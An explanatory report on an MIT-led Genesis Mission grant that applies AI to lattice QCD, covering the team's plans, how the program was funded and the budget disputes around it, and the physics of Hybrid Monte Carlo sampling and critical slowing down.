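# The Genesis Mission grant for AI in lattice QCD: the project, its methods and its evidence

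## The award and the physics behind it

"Lattice QCD at the Intelligence Frontier" is a research project in theoretical particle and nuclear physics, led by William Detmold of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The U.S. Department of Energy funds it through the Genesis Mission, a program that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with artificial intelligence (AI). The project's physicists use supercomputers to calculate the effects of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. These calculations are slow and need a lot of computing power, and the team wants to make them faster with AI.

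The Department of Energy announced the award on October 8, 2026, along with 11 others in Phase II, the larger of the program's two grant sizes, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department described each project in one sentence, writing that this one will "integrate Super Intelligence with supercomputing calculations of fundamental particle physics" and so speed up discoveries about the building blocks of the universe. Super Intelligence, or SI, is the department's term in that announcement for the AI it funds.

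Carnegie Mellon University published a second account the same week, Heidi Opdyke's *CMU Physicist Joins Genesis Effort to Use AI To Understand the Universe* (2026). Opdyke reports that Colin Morningstar, a physics professor at the university, is on the team, and that its members come from the USQCD Collaboration, the national association of researchers in this field.

The project studies the inside of the atomic nucleus, although a headline about understanding the universe may lead readers to expect galaxies and dark matter. Carnegie Mellon physicists take part in three Genesis projects. The one in cosmology, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Powering the Future of Cosmology With AI* describes, is a separate effort to build a shared data service for astronomical surveys. The two subjects overlap in one of the several branches of lattice physics, the study of matter as hot as it was in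 the first microseconds after the Big Bang.

### Quarks, gluons and the strong force

Nearly all of an atom's mass sits in its nucleus, a cluster of protons and neutrons, which are themselves made of quarks. Physicists know six kinds of quark, but ordinary matter needs only the two lightest, "up" and "down". In the simplest description, a proton has two ups and a down, and a neutron has two downs and an up. Inside a real proton, pairs of quarks and antiquarks (their counterparts with opposite charge) also constantly appear and vanish, which is one reason its properties are so hard to calculate.

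The two up quarks in a proton repel each other because they have the same electric charge, but the strong force overcomes this repulsion. Particles called gluons carry the strong force, much as photons, the particles of light, carry the electromagnetic force. Quarks respond to the strong force because they have a second kind of charge, called "color", which is unrelated to ordinary color. The theory of this charge is quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, after the Greek word for color.

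QCD resembles the theory of electromagnetism, except that gluons have color charge and so act on one another as well as on quarks. Photons have no electric charge, so two beams of light pass through each other practically undisturbed. Because of this difference, the pull between two quarks does not fade with distance as the electric force does. If something drags a quark and an antiquark apart, the energy stored between them grows until it can create a new quark-antiquark pair. Experimenters therefore find only composite particles, called hadrons, and never a lone quark.

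The same stored energy accounts for most of the mass of ordinary matter. The masses of a proton's three quarks add up to only about one percent of the proton's mass. Almost all the rest comes from the motion of the quarks and the energy of the gluon field. A physicist deriving the proton's mass from QCD therefore cannot treat the gluons as a small correction to the quarks.

Pen-and-paper methods in this part of physics depend on corrections being small. To work out how two electrons scatter, a theorist first calculates the simplest process, the exchange of one photon, then adds the effects of more complicated exchanges. Because the electromagnetic force is weak, each step contributes far less than the one before, and a few steps give an excellent answer. David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered in 1973 that the strong force weakens as the energy of the process rises, so the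 same method works for high-energy collisions in particle accelerators. At the much lower energies of quarks inside a proton at rest, the force is so strong that later steps matter as much as early ones, and the sum never settles on an answer. Nobody has found an exact solution of the full theory that would make the sum unnecessary.

This gap also causes problems outside the study of protons. Particle physicists look for undiscovered forces by measuring how often one kind of quark turns into another and comparing the rate with the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. But the decaying quark is always inside a hadron, which also affects the measured rate. Without a reliable QCD calculation, physicists cannot separate the effect of the hadron from that of the decay itself, and a precise, expensive measurement loses much of its value. Nuclear physicists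 have a related problem. The force that holds protons and neutrons together in a nucleus is a leftover effect of the force between quarks, so in principle they should be able to derive it from QCD.

### A grid in place of space and time

In 1974 the physicist Kenneth Wilson proposed an alternative for cases where the step-by-step method fails. He replaced continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, of separate points. He placed the quarks on the points and the gluon field on the links between neighboring points. Lattice QCD is the numerical study of the theory in this form.

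In continuous space, the gluon field has values at infinitely many points, too many for any computer to store. A grid makes the number of points finite. With 64 points along each direction of space and 128 along time, the grid has about 34 million points, and about a billion numbers describe the gluon field on it completely. A supercomputer can handle that much data. It produces many samples of the field, with the frequencies given by QCD, and physicists average over them to obtain a mass or a decay rate.

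The grid is artificial, so physicists have to remove its effects. They repeat the calculation with the points closer and closer together and work out the value that the results approach as the spacing shrinks to zero. They use a few measured quantities to fix the strength of the force and the masses of the quarks, and do not adjust the theory afterward to fit each new particle. Everything else they calculate is a prediction, with an error estimate that other groups can check.

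Finer grids take more computation, partly because they have more points. The standard method also produces each sample by changing the previous one slightly, and on a fine grid it takes many more changes to reach a sample that is effectively independent of the earlier one. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and it was the first target in the plan from Detmold's group.

### Neural networks and training

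A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation to the sums (setting negative ones to zero, for example) and passes the results to the next layer. With enough weights, the network can approximate very complicated relationships between input and output.

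Training is the search for good weights. The programmer chooses a score that measures how far the network's output is from what it should be. The weights start out random. The computer works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would improve or worsen the score, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this, often many thousands of times. Nobody writes the rule that the finished network applies. This is a serious drawback for physicists, who must be able to defend the error bar on every result, so the methods they favor include a separate correction for the network's mistakes.

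In lattice QCD, a neural network that generates gluon fields can in principle be trained without ready-made samples, which is an advantage over most other uses of neural networks. The theory gives the relative probability of any field on the grid, and the programmer can build the training score from that. A network that recognizes tumors, by contrast, can only learn from examples that doctors have labeled.

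Lawrence (2025), in *Machine-learning approaches to accelerating lattice simulations*, describes explosive growth of interest in these methods over the past decade. He calls networks that generate samples a promising approach to critical slowing down. He separately treats "signal-to-noise" problems, in which random fluctuations between samples obscure the quantity physicists want to measure. Generating samples faster helps with these problems only indirectly, by providing more samples to average over.

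The project also involves large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These are neural networks too, trained on text. When such a model can use tools to edit a program, start a job on a computer and react to the result, the system is called an agent. Agents can help lattice physicists with the considerable work around the calculation, but they do not deal with the physics of the strong force itself.

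### The team and its plan in March 2026

The most detailed public description of the plan found so far is a set of slides that predates the award, MIT's *Lattice QCD at the Intelligence Frontier*. The slides are for a twenty-minute talk by Detmold and his MIT colleague Phiala Shanahan, scheduled for March 31, 2026, in the timetable of MIT's *Genesis Preparation Workshop for 13 and 14* (2026). The proposal was not due until May 19, and the slides include the warning that "exact plans are still developing across the consortium". They are good evidence of what the physicists intended, but weaker evidence of what the department agreed to fund.

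Detmold and Shanahan presented the project as an effort of USQCD, which has about 200 members at universities and eight Department of Energy laboratories. Its members study the decays of quarks and leptons (electrons and their relatives), the masses and inner structure of hadrons and nuclei, matter under extreme conditions, and possible strong forces beyond the Standard Model. Some work on quantum computing for theories like QCD. The collaboration runs computers built for lattice calculations and has maintained shared software since 2001 with money from SciDAC, a Department of Energy program for scientific computing. The March list included seven of the 11 members of its executive committee, among them the chair, Tom Blum of the University of Connecticut, and his deputy, Detmold.

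The list had 23 names from six universities, five national laboratories and the chip maker NVIDIA. The table shows them with the work the slides assigned to each institution.

| Institution | People on the March 2026 list | Planned line of work |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | William Detmold, Phiala Shanahan, Saman Amarasinghe | Slowdown problem; agents for code; data analysis |
| Columbia University | Norman Christ | Slowdown problem |
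| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Aida El Khadra | Slowdown problem |
| Michigan State University | Huey-Wen Lin, Alexei Bazavov | Data analysis |
| University of Connecticut | Tom Blum | None given |
| William & Mary | Kostas Orginos, Andreas Stathopoulos | None given |
| Fermilab | Andreas Kronfeld, Mike Wagman, George Fleming | Agents for workflows |
| Jefferson Lab | Robert Edwards | Agents for workflows; data analysis |
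| Brookhaven National Laboratory | Peter Boyle, Chris Kelly | Agents for code |
| Argonne National Laboratory | James Osborn | None given |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Andre Walker-Loud, Aydin Buluc, Sherry Li | None given |
| NVIDIA | Kate Clark, Balint Joo, Evan Weinberg | Agents for code |
| Google DeepMind | To be confirmed | None given |

Although the department's announcement mentions only particle physics, the physicists on the list are split almost evenly between particle and nuclear physics. Most of the other people listed are computing specialists.

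The first of the four lines of work addresses the slowdown problem. Detmold and Shanahan called normalizing flows, a type of neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples of the gluon field, the most promising remedy. Christ, whose university shares this line of work, also leads another, smaller Genesis project, "AI-accelerated sampling for critical slowing down in lattice QCD". Brookhaven Lab (2026) lists it among the Phase I projects that the lab leads or contributes to. Because both grants address the same problem and at least one person will probably work on both, it may be hard to tell later which grant funded a given advance.

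For the second line, Fermilab and Jefferson Lab planned to develop agents that manage work on supercomputers. A lattice calculation consists of many separate jobs, and someone has to submit them, move files, notice failures and restart jobs. The two laboratories would build on FemtoMind, which Fermilab (2026) describes as a multi-lab effort. FemtoMind also includes Brookhaven and Argonne and is part of the American Science Cloud, the department's platform for linking its computers and data.

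Brookhaven, MIT and NVIDIA took the third line of work, on agents that write code, adapt it to new machines and make it run faster. Lattice programs need this work whenever the hardware changes, and NVIDIA has helped develop them since 2010. Jefferson Lab, MIT and Michigan State took the fourth, on analyzing petabyte-scale datasets (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) stored across several sites. The slides give few details of the methods for this line, which is the vaguest of the four.

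Detmold and Shanahan also proposed using Genesis money to open USQCD's traineeship to more institutions. The traineeship has run since 2022 and includes a two-semester online class and a summer internship at a national laboratory. The two had asked the whole collaboration for further ideas, so the proposal may have grown after March.

It is hard to tell how much of this remains in the funded project, because the department's one-sentence description could fit all four lines of work and singles out none of them. Berkeley Lab has since listed itself as a partner, pending final funding agreements. Google DeepMind's part is less certain. Shanahan has worked with the company on critical slowing down for several years, but in March its entry on the team list was still "TBC", with no names.

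Morningstar was not on the March list, but Carnegie Mellon described him as a team member in October. His inclusion makes sense because he does the kind of lattice calculations the project is meant to speed up. His role is unclear, since neither the slides nor the department's announcement specifies a task for him.

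## How the Genesis Mission chose and pays for the project

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration compared the mission in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The order put the Department of Energy in charge and set the goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department then listed 26 challenges for AI, from fusion energy to digitizing old nuclear records. IFP, a think tank that supports the program in principle, considers this too many and points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

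The department gave out the first money in December 2025, awarding $320 million to AI projects, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Much of it went into shared tools such as the American Science Cloud. The lattice physicists later cited FemtoMind, their part of that platform, as evidence that they were ready for a large grant.

### The call for proposals

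University researchers got a broader chance to apply in March 2026, when the department invited proposals for a share of $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*). Six of its offices took part, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a notice from NJIT to its own researchers. One was the Office of Science, which pays for most U.S. research in particle and nuclear physics.

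Phase I grants last nine months, and the winners may then apply for Phase II, according to Florida State University, whose researchers won four Phase I grants. Each is worth $500,000 to $750,000, according to Almeida (2026) in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, a blog post for a company that sells grant-writing software. Phase II grants pay $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*. Teams that considered themselves ready could skip Phase I, as Detmold's team did.

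A Phase II team had to combine national laboratories, companies and nonprofit institutions such as universities, and any of them could lead it. This rule helps explain why NVIDIA and Google DeepMind appeared on the March list, although, according to the MIT slides, the team did not plan to give its industry partners any Genesis money.

Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the program, says in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that it received more than 5,000 proposals. He called this a department record, about two and a half times the response to the next largest competition. The figure includes both small and large bids, so the odds for a Phase II team like Detmold's are unclear.

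### The July and October awards

The Department of Energy announced the first 278 winning projects on July 22 in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. The largest by far was Prometheus, a $60 million nuclear power project that Idaho National Laboratory leads. NC State (2026), a partner in Prometheus, described it as the round's only Phase II award, which leaves 277 projects in Phase I.

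The lattice project's award did not come until October 8, when the department announced 12 more Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I awards.

| Round | Phase I projects | Phase II projects | Phase II money |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2026 | 277 | 1 | $60 million |
| October 8, 2026 | 6 | 12 | $159 million |
| Both rounds | 283 | 13 | $219 million |

These rounds add up to 296 projects, but the Department of Energy counted 297 for the first year. It may have added a project between the two announcements. Either way, fewer than 6 percent of the proposals won.

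If Almeida is right about the size of a Phase I grant, 283 of them cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. Adding the Phase II grants brings the total to between $360 million and $430 million, well above the $293 million in the call. The department may have found extra money, or it may plan to pay for the later years of the three-year grants out of future budgets.

Selection did not guarantee funding. When the department published the July list, it warned that it could cancel negotiations and withdraw a selection for any reason. Berkeley Lab described its part in the lattice project as pending final agreements, which suggests that the October winners went through a similar negotiation stage.

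### What the project may receive

The 12 October grants average $13.25 million, or about $4.4 million a year if all of them run for three years. The department published only the total, and the amount for the lattice project alone does not seem to be public as of early December 2026.

The best guide to the project's funding is the team's plan from March. Detmold and Shanahan expected the call to offer $2 million to $5 million a year for three years, which matches the range that Mississippi State gave. They planned a budget of about $3 million to $4 million a year, or $9 million to $12 million in total, somewhat below the October average.

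The final award could well be larger. Twelve grants at the $15 million limit would have totaled $180 million, only $21 million more than the department awarded, so if none exceeded the limit, most must be fairly close to it. But Prometheus got four times the limit, so the limit may not have applied to every project.

The team intended to spend the money on students, postdoctoral researchers and research staff. Split evenly among the 11 universities and laboratories on the March list, the planned budget would give each about $270,000 to $360,000 a year, enough for a few junior researchers. Detmold and Shanahan compared the scale with that of earlier SciDAC lattice grants.

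The team planned to supply most of its own computing power. It would use the lattice computers at Jefferson Lab, Fermilab and Brookhaven, and it expected early access to new hardware through its partners. The July winners also gained access to AI models, software and supercomputers through the Genesis platform, and the October winners presumably have the same access. The research costs more than the grant, since the department also pays for much of this equipment.

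### Topic 14C and the question of open competition

Detmold and Shanahan wrote their proposal for topic 14C of the call, and quoted part of the topic in their slides. It covers AI methods for drawing scientific conclusions from complex datasets, including those of a petabyte or more, and requires physicists to work with data scientists and industry. Some of its aims, such as automated data analysis and more precise experiments, would suit many branches of particle physics. A much narrower aim is to address "the critical slowdown problem in Lattice QCD".

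The March plan closely matches the quoted passage. Its first line of work addresses the slowdown, its fourth deals with petabyte-scale data, and NVIDIA and Google DeepMind are the industry participants. The two lines of work on agents are less closely related to the passage.

The fit resulted partly from encouragement. According to the slides, program managers from the department's particle physics, nuclear physics and computing programs had all told the team it was ready for Phase II. One called USQCD "very well positioned" to apply. Another said of the sentence on the slowdown, "that sentence is there for you guys". Detmold and Shanahan used this to argue that MIT should lead the bid, because its group "owned" the problem.

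There is an innocent explanation for all of this. Program managers have to know their fields, and they tend to write calls around problems they think someone can solve. There was already promising work on critical slowing down, much of it from MIT. Almost any call on the subject would also have favored members of USQCD, because USQCD is a national body. Managers also routinely tell researchers whether an idea suits a program, which saves both sides the work of a hopeless proposal.

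The concern is that groups that did not get the same message could be at a disadvantage. A team that believes a call was meant for it can work for months on a proposal with more confidence than its rivals and attract stronger partners. Other teams may decide not to apply. Reviewers may then have a weaker set of proposals to choose from, even if they judge each one fairly.

The slides don't establish whether this happened. They give only the team's side, and Detmold and Shanahan had reason to stress their chances because they were making a case for their project to colleagues at MIT. They gave no dates for the remarks. If the managers spoke after the call came out on March 17, any other group could have asked them the same question.

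The slides also include the line "Other groups vying to lead project too". This could refer to rival proposals, or to USQCD members elsewhere who wanted to lead this one. The department described its July selection as a "rigorous merit review", but the number of proposals under topic 14C does not appear to be public.

Norman Christ has a Phase I grant for the same problem, but he was also on the MIT team's list, so his grant is not evidence of a rival. It could still lead to a second large grant. Phase I winners have until December 17, 2026 to apply for Phase II, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). That is less than five months after the July announcement, so applicants will have to rely on early results from a nine-month project.

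### Where the money comes from

According to IFP, most Genesis money comes from the department's regular annual budget, either through the Office of Science, which has about $8 billion a year, or through funds that the laboratories set aside for their own research. Some of it pays for work that the Office of Science was already funding. The One Big Beautiful Bill, a 2025 budget law, added $150 million for civilian research with AI and $115 million for the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. Even if all $150 million went into the $320 million round and the $293 million call, it would cover only about a quarter of their combined total.

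Physicists therefore had reason to wonder which other research would get less money. Soon after the executive order, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science would shrink as the department set up new offices, including one for AI. In March 2026 the department told scientists that it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics programs. All the physicists Cho interviewed for *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026) expected Genesis to squeeze their budgets.

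The merger matters to lattice theorists because they get money from both programs. A department spokesperson said it would leave the Office of Science "best positioned to meet its goals" (McKenzie 2026, *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*). Young-Kee Kim, a particle physicist at the University of Chicago, told Cho that the department merged the programs because it had lost many employees and could not run as many separate programs. The merger alone is therefore weak evidence that the department was moving money to AI.

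Almeida made a more specific accusation in April. By his account, nuclear physics had about $196 million left for research grants in 2026 after an 18 percent cut, and the department expected to take another 10 percent from each Office of Science program for Genesis. He wrote that this would leave no money to renew the roughly one-third of ordinary nuclear physics grants that were about to expire.

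He named no source for these numbers, and they are not entirely consistent. He opened the post with a cut of "roughly a third", which is more than his two percentages combined. He also did not say clearly what the 10 percent applies to. Ten percent of the research grants would be about $20 million, but 10 percent of the whole nuclear physics budget would be $87 million, close to half of all research money.

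Official figures support part of this account. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026), a presentation by the head of the merged program, gives the budgets that Congress approved for 2026. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* gives the earlier budgets and the cuts that the White House proposed.

| Program | 2024 budget | 2025 budget | 2026 request | 2026 budget |
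|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | $1,200 million | $1,225 million | $1,113 million | $1,235 million |
| Nuclear physics | $804 million | $826 million | $768 million | $866 million |

Congress rejected the cuts and gave both programs slightly more than in 2025. The increase for particle physics may not be real growth, because its 2026 budget also includes accelerator research that used to have its own office.

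Lattice theorists depend on the research share of these budgets, since the rest pays for building and running large facilities. According to Rameika's figures, research received 35 percent of the particle physics budget in 2026 ($431 million) and 23 percent of the nuclear physics budget (about $199 million). The nuclear physics amount is close to Almeida's $196 million, so he was probably right about how much was left. Rameika's figures do not confirm the 18 percent cut or that Genesis caused it.

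Construction may explain at least part of any cut. The Electron-Ion Collider, a new accelerator being built at Brookhaven, received $110 million for construction in 2025. In 2026, construction took 20 percent of the nuclear physics budget, or about $173 million. If the two documents count construction in the same way, construction funding grew by about $63 million while the whole budget grew by $41 million, so other nuclear physics spending had to shrink with or without Genesis.

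Ordinary grants did not stop altogether. On March 27, 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $320 million for 217 university and industry projects in several fields, including nuclear and particle physics. This is separate from the $320 million for AI in December. It is unclear how many of these grants renewed existing nuclear physics projects, the group Almeida was worried about.

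In an interview with Zhang (2026), published on November 20 as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed the reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Genesis pays for physics too, and Rameika presented it to physicists as something both of their programs take part in. When a lattice theorist wins a Genesis grant, money from the science budget still goes to lattice theory, but only for work that involves AI, so a nuclear physicist with no use for AI has fewer grants to apply for.

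The lattice project's planned $3 million to $4 million a year is about half a percent of what the two programs spend on research, too little to have much effect on either. The net effect on lattice theorists depends on how many of their ordinary grants survive, and there seem to be no public figures for that.

### The budget for 2027

The project's later years may depend on Congress. For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. It also asked Congress to cut the Office of Science by 13 percent, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Particle and nuclear physics would lose 9 percent each, and the American Institute of Physics found that the cuts to the office's programs would fall largely on research. The request would openly give AI more money and the rest of physics less,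 which physicists suspected the department of doing already.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, Wilkinson (2026) reported on November 23 in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress has not yet agreed on a budget, so the department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

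Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and that he was asking Congress for more. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the program, and companies $2.5 billion, in forms such as computing time and access to AI models. But the agencies' money comes out of federal research funding, which the White House's senior science adviser said on the day of the July awards would fall overall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should not replace research at other agencies.

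Gil also wants Congress to write the Genesis Mission into law. It is now based on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. A three-year grant that starts in late 2026 would run until late 2029, several months into the next president's term.

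## How a lattice QCD calculation works and why it slows down

A lattice QCD calculation has two main stages. A supercomputer first generates samples of the gluon field, then calculates how quarks would move through each sample. Critical slowing down occurs in the first stage.

### A probability for every gluon field

Each link of the grid carries a 3×3 matrix of complex numbers. A quark can have any of three colors, or a quantum mixture of them, and the matrix specifies how its color changes as it moves along the link. The matrices belong to a family called SU(3), and eight independent numbers determine each one. The grid has four links per point, one for each dimension of space and time, so a grid of 34 million points needs about a billion numbers. A complete set of matrices is called a configuration, written U.

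QCD assigns every configuration a number called the action, S(U), and the probability of the configuration is proportional to exp(−S(U)). In Wilson's original version, the computer finds the gluons' share of the action by going around every smallest square of the grid, or plaquette, and multiplying the four matrices on its sides:

S_g(U) = β Σ [1 − ⅓ Re Tr U_p]

The sum runs over all plaquettes, U_p is the product for plaquette p, and Re Tr U_p is the real part of the sum of its diagonal entries. Where the product is the identity matrix, the field is calm and the plaquette adds nothing to the sum. The number β sets the strength of the force. Each calm configuration is more likely than any disordered one, but there are far more disordered ones, so typical samples lie in between.

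The average of a physical quantity O is then a sum over all possible configurations, known as a path integral. Briceño (2025), in *Introduction to Lattice Field Theory*, gives it in this form:

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ DU O(U) det M(U) exp(−S_g(U))

O(U) is the value of the quantity on one configuration, and ∫ DU means summing over every possible value of every link matrix. Z is the same integral without O(U), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the original quantum theory, the weights are complex numbers that largely cancel one another. Lattice physicists avoid this cancellation by treating time as imaginary, which turns the weights into ordinary probabilities.

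The remaining factor, the determinant det M(U), accounts for the quark-antiquark pairs that appear and vanish. Ordinary numbers on a grid cannot reproduce the rules quarks obey, so theorists do the quark part of the sum exactly, by hand, which gives this determinant. M(U) is the Dirac matrix, which describes how a quark moves between neighboring points through the field U. Each kind of quark contributes one such determinant. Physicists often include these determinants in the action, so that exp(−S(U)) stands for the whole weight.

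The determinant takes up much of the computing time. M has 12 rows for every grid point (three colors times four spin components), or about 400 million rows on the grid above. The number of operations needed to calculate a determinant directly grows as the cube of the number of rows, so a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need several years for each one. Physicists instead introduce an extra random field, the pseudofermion field, whose average effect equals that of the determinant. The computer then only has to solve systems of linear equations involving M, which is slow but feasible. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the standard approach, and seven of its authors were also on the March list for the Genesis project.

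Some studies leave out the determinant. The simplified theory, called pure gauge theory, has gluons but no quark pairs. Simulating it takes much less computation. Many tests of new algorithms use this theory, so good results in those tests do not automatically carry over to full QCD.

The method also requires the determinant to be positive, because a probability cannot be negative or complex. In matter with many more quarks than antiquarks, such as the inside of a neutron star, the determinant is complex, so standard sampling fails, a problem that faster sampling would not solve.

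### Hybrid Monte Carlo

No computer can add up every configuration, and choosing configurations at random does not work either, because nearly all of them have a negligible probability. Physicists instead generate N configurations with the right frequencies and take a plain average:

⟨O⟩ ≈ (1/N) [O(U₁) + O(U₂) + … + O(U_N)]

The standard method for generating them is Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), which Simon Duane, Anthony Kennedy, Brian Pendleton and Duncan Roweth published in 1987. It makes each configuration from the one before. The idea is to treat the configuration as a ball on a hilly landscape whose height is the action. The ball's total energy, H, is its energy of motion plus S(U). One update has three steps:

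1. The computer gives every link a random momentum, drawn from a bell curve.
2. It simulates the motion of all the links for a while in small time steps, with the slope of the action as the force. The links end up in a new configuration, U′.
3. It compares the total energy before and after. If the energy changed by ΔH, the computer accepts U′ with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)). Otherwise it keeps the old configuration and counts it again.

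A perfect simulation of the motion would conserve energy, so the computer would accept every proposal. In practice, the finite time steps make the energy drift a little. The computer always accepts a proposal that lowers the energy. It accepts a rise of 0.1 with a probability of 90 percent and a rise of 1 with a probability of 37 percent.

The last step makes HMC exact. Crude time steps lead to more rejected proposals, but the configurations still appear with the correct frequencies in a long enough run. Physicists can use the same kind of test to correct neural networks that propose gluon fields.

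The step size is a compromise, because smaller steps raise the acceptance rate but larger steps move the field further for the same amount of computation (Cheng and Stratikopoulou, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Normalizing Flows for Lattice Quantum Field Theories*). Physicists also discard the beginning of every run, because the first configurations still depend on the arbitrary starting point.

Older algorithms changed one link at a time. That works in pure gauge theory, but the quark determinant depends on every link, so changing even one requires a calculation over the whole grid. HMC moves all the links together, so each of these calculations serves all of them. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) attributes HMC's dominance in simulations with quarks to its combination of global updates and an exact acceptance test. The main alternative it discusses,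 Langevin dynamics, adds random noise as the field evolves and is generally less efficient, particularly on fine grids.

### Quark propagators

Once the configurations exist, physicists use them to measure physical quantities. The basic ingredient is the quark propagator, which describes how a quark created at one point of the grid travels to the others through a given gluon field. Mathematically, it is the inverse of the Dirac matrix. The full inverse would have more than 10¹⁷ entries on a grid of 34 million points, so physicists calculate only the parts they need, by solving the equation

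M ψ = η

The source η is zero everywhere except at one grid point, for one color and one spin component. The solution ψ then describes how the quark propagates from that point to every other. Covering all colors and spins takes 12 solutions. The computer finds each one by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly until the error is small enough. Physicists combine the propagators into correlation functions, from which they can calculate particle masses.

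According to Boyle and colleagues, this stage requires many thousands of propagators for each configuration. The work is easy to divide because different computers can handle different configurations at the same time. HMC is harder to speed up with more hardware because each update can start only after the previous one has finished.

Solving the equations also slows down, because the number of improvement rounds grows as the grid gets finer or the quarks get lighter. In the early 2000s, simulations with realistic quark masses seemed out of reach, but better algorithms made them possible. One of these, multigrid, first solves a coarser version of the problem, which quickly removes errors that extend over long distances. Aarts, Bali and colleagues (2026) report in *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* that multigrid made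 simulations with one widely used program ten times faster. Moving the work to graphics processors reduced the computing time, counted in hours per machine, by another factor of ten.

A set of configurations, called an ensemble, stays useful for more than a decade. Research groups share ensembles through the International Lattice Data Grid and use them to measure quantities that nobody had in mind when the ensembles were made. One faster run of HMC can therefore benefit many later studies.

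### The continuum limit

Physicists can't set the grid spacing directly in the program that generates configurations. They choose β and the quark masses, then work out the spacing by calculating a quantity already known from experiment. Briceño uses the mass of the Omega baryon, a particle made of three strange quarks. The calculation gives this mass multiplied by the spacing, which is a pure number. If that number is 0.85, dividing it by the measured mass of 1,672 MeV gives a spacing of about 0.1 femtometers (1 fm is 10⁻¹⁵ meters). A proton is about 1.7 fm across. Physicists set the quark masses in a similar way, usually by adjusting them until the calculated masses of the pion and the kaon, two light particles, match the measured ones.

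They then repeat the calculation at several spacings and extrapolate to zero spacing. Suppose a quantity is 1.04 at a spacing of 0.1 fm and 1.01 at 0.05 fm. If the error shrinks as the square of the spacing, as it does for many versions of the grid, the result in continuous space is 1.00. Real results also have statistical errors, and the assumed formula is only approximate. Using a smaller spacing shortens the extrapolation, which reduces the error from the formula.

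Researchers can put QCD on a grid in several ways, which give different answers at any finite spacing but should agree in the continuum limit. Research groups can therefore check one another's work by comparing results from different methods. They also have to make the box large enough, typically several femtometers across, because a particle has the wrong energy in a box that is too small.

Current calculations use spacings of about 0.04 to 0.1 fm and grids of 10 million to a billion points, according to Aarts and colleagues. Heavy quarks need the finest grids because their effects occur over shorter distances. For the bottom quark, Boyle and colleagues proposed a grid of 256³×512 points with a spacing of 0.04 fm. They estimated that the calculation would take 12,000 hours, or about 500 days, on a machine sustaining 10¹⁸ operations a second, compared with 25 hours for a 64³×128 grid with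 about twice the spacing. The larger grid has 256 times as many points and would take 480 times as long, so the estimate seems to include little slowdown beyond that caused by the extra points.

### Autocorrelation

The statistical error of an average over N independent configurations shrinks as 1/√N. But HMC makes each configuration by changing the last one, so neighbors in the chain resemble each other and contain less new information. Physicists measure this resemblance with the autocorrelation function ρ(t), which compares the values of a quantity t updates apart. It is 1 for t = 0 and falls toward 0 as the chain loses its memory. Adding it up gives the integrated autocorrelation time:

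τ = ½ + ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …

The squared statistical error is then

(error)² = (σ²/N) × 2τ

where σ² is the variance of the quantity from one configuration to the next. For independent configurations τ is ½, and the formula reduces to the usual one. If τ is 50, a chain of 10,000 configurations is worth only 100 independent ones, and the error is ten times as large as a naive calculation would suggest. The value of τ depends on the quantity, so the same chain may be long enough for one measurement and far too short for another.

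It is also easy to underestimate τ, because a run cannot reveal fluctuations that take longer than the run itself. Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta (2010) studied this problem in *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations* by cutting a very long simulation into short pieces and estimating the error of a particle mass from each piece alone. The standard method usually gave too small an error, fairly often by a factor of two. They proposed a more conservative formula, which adds an allowance for slow changes that a short run would miss.

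### Critical slowing down

As the grid gets finer, the autocorrelation time grows. Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for lattice QCD*, a review that Shanahan co-wrote, give the usual scaling law for a fixed cost per update:

cost per independent sample ∝ 2τ ∝ a^(−z)

Here a is the grid spacing and z is an exponent that depends on the algorithm and the quantity. If z is 2, halving the spacing quadruples the autocorrelation time.

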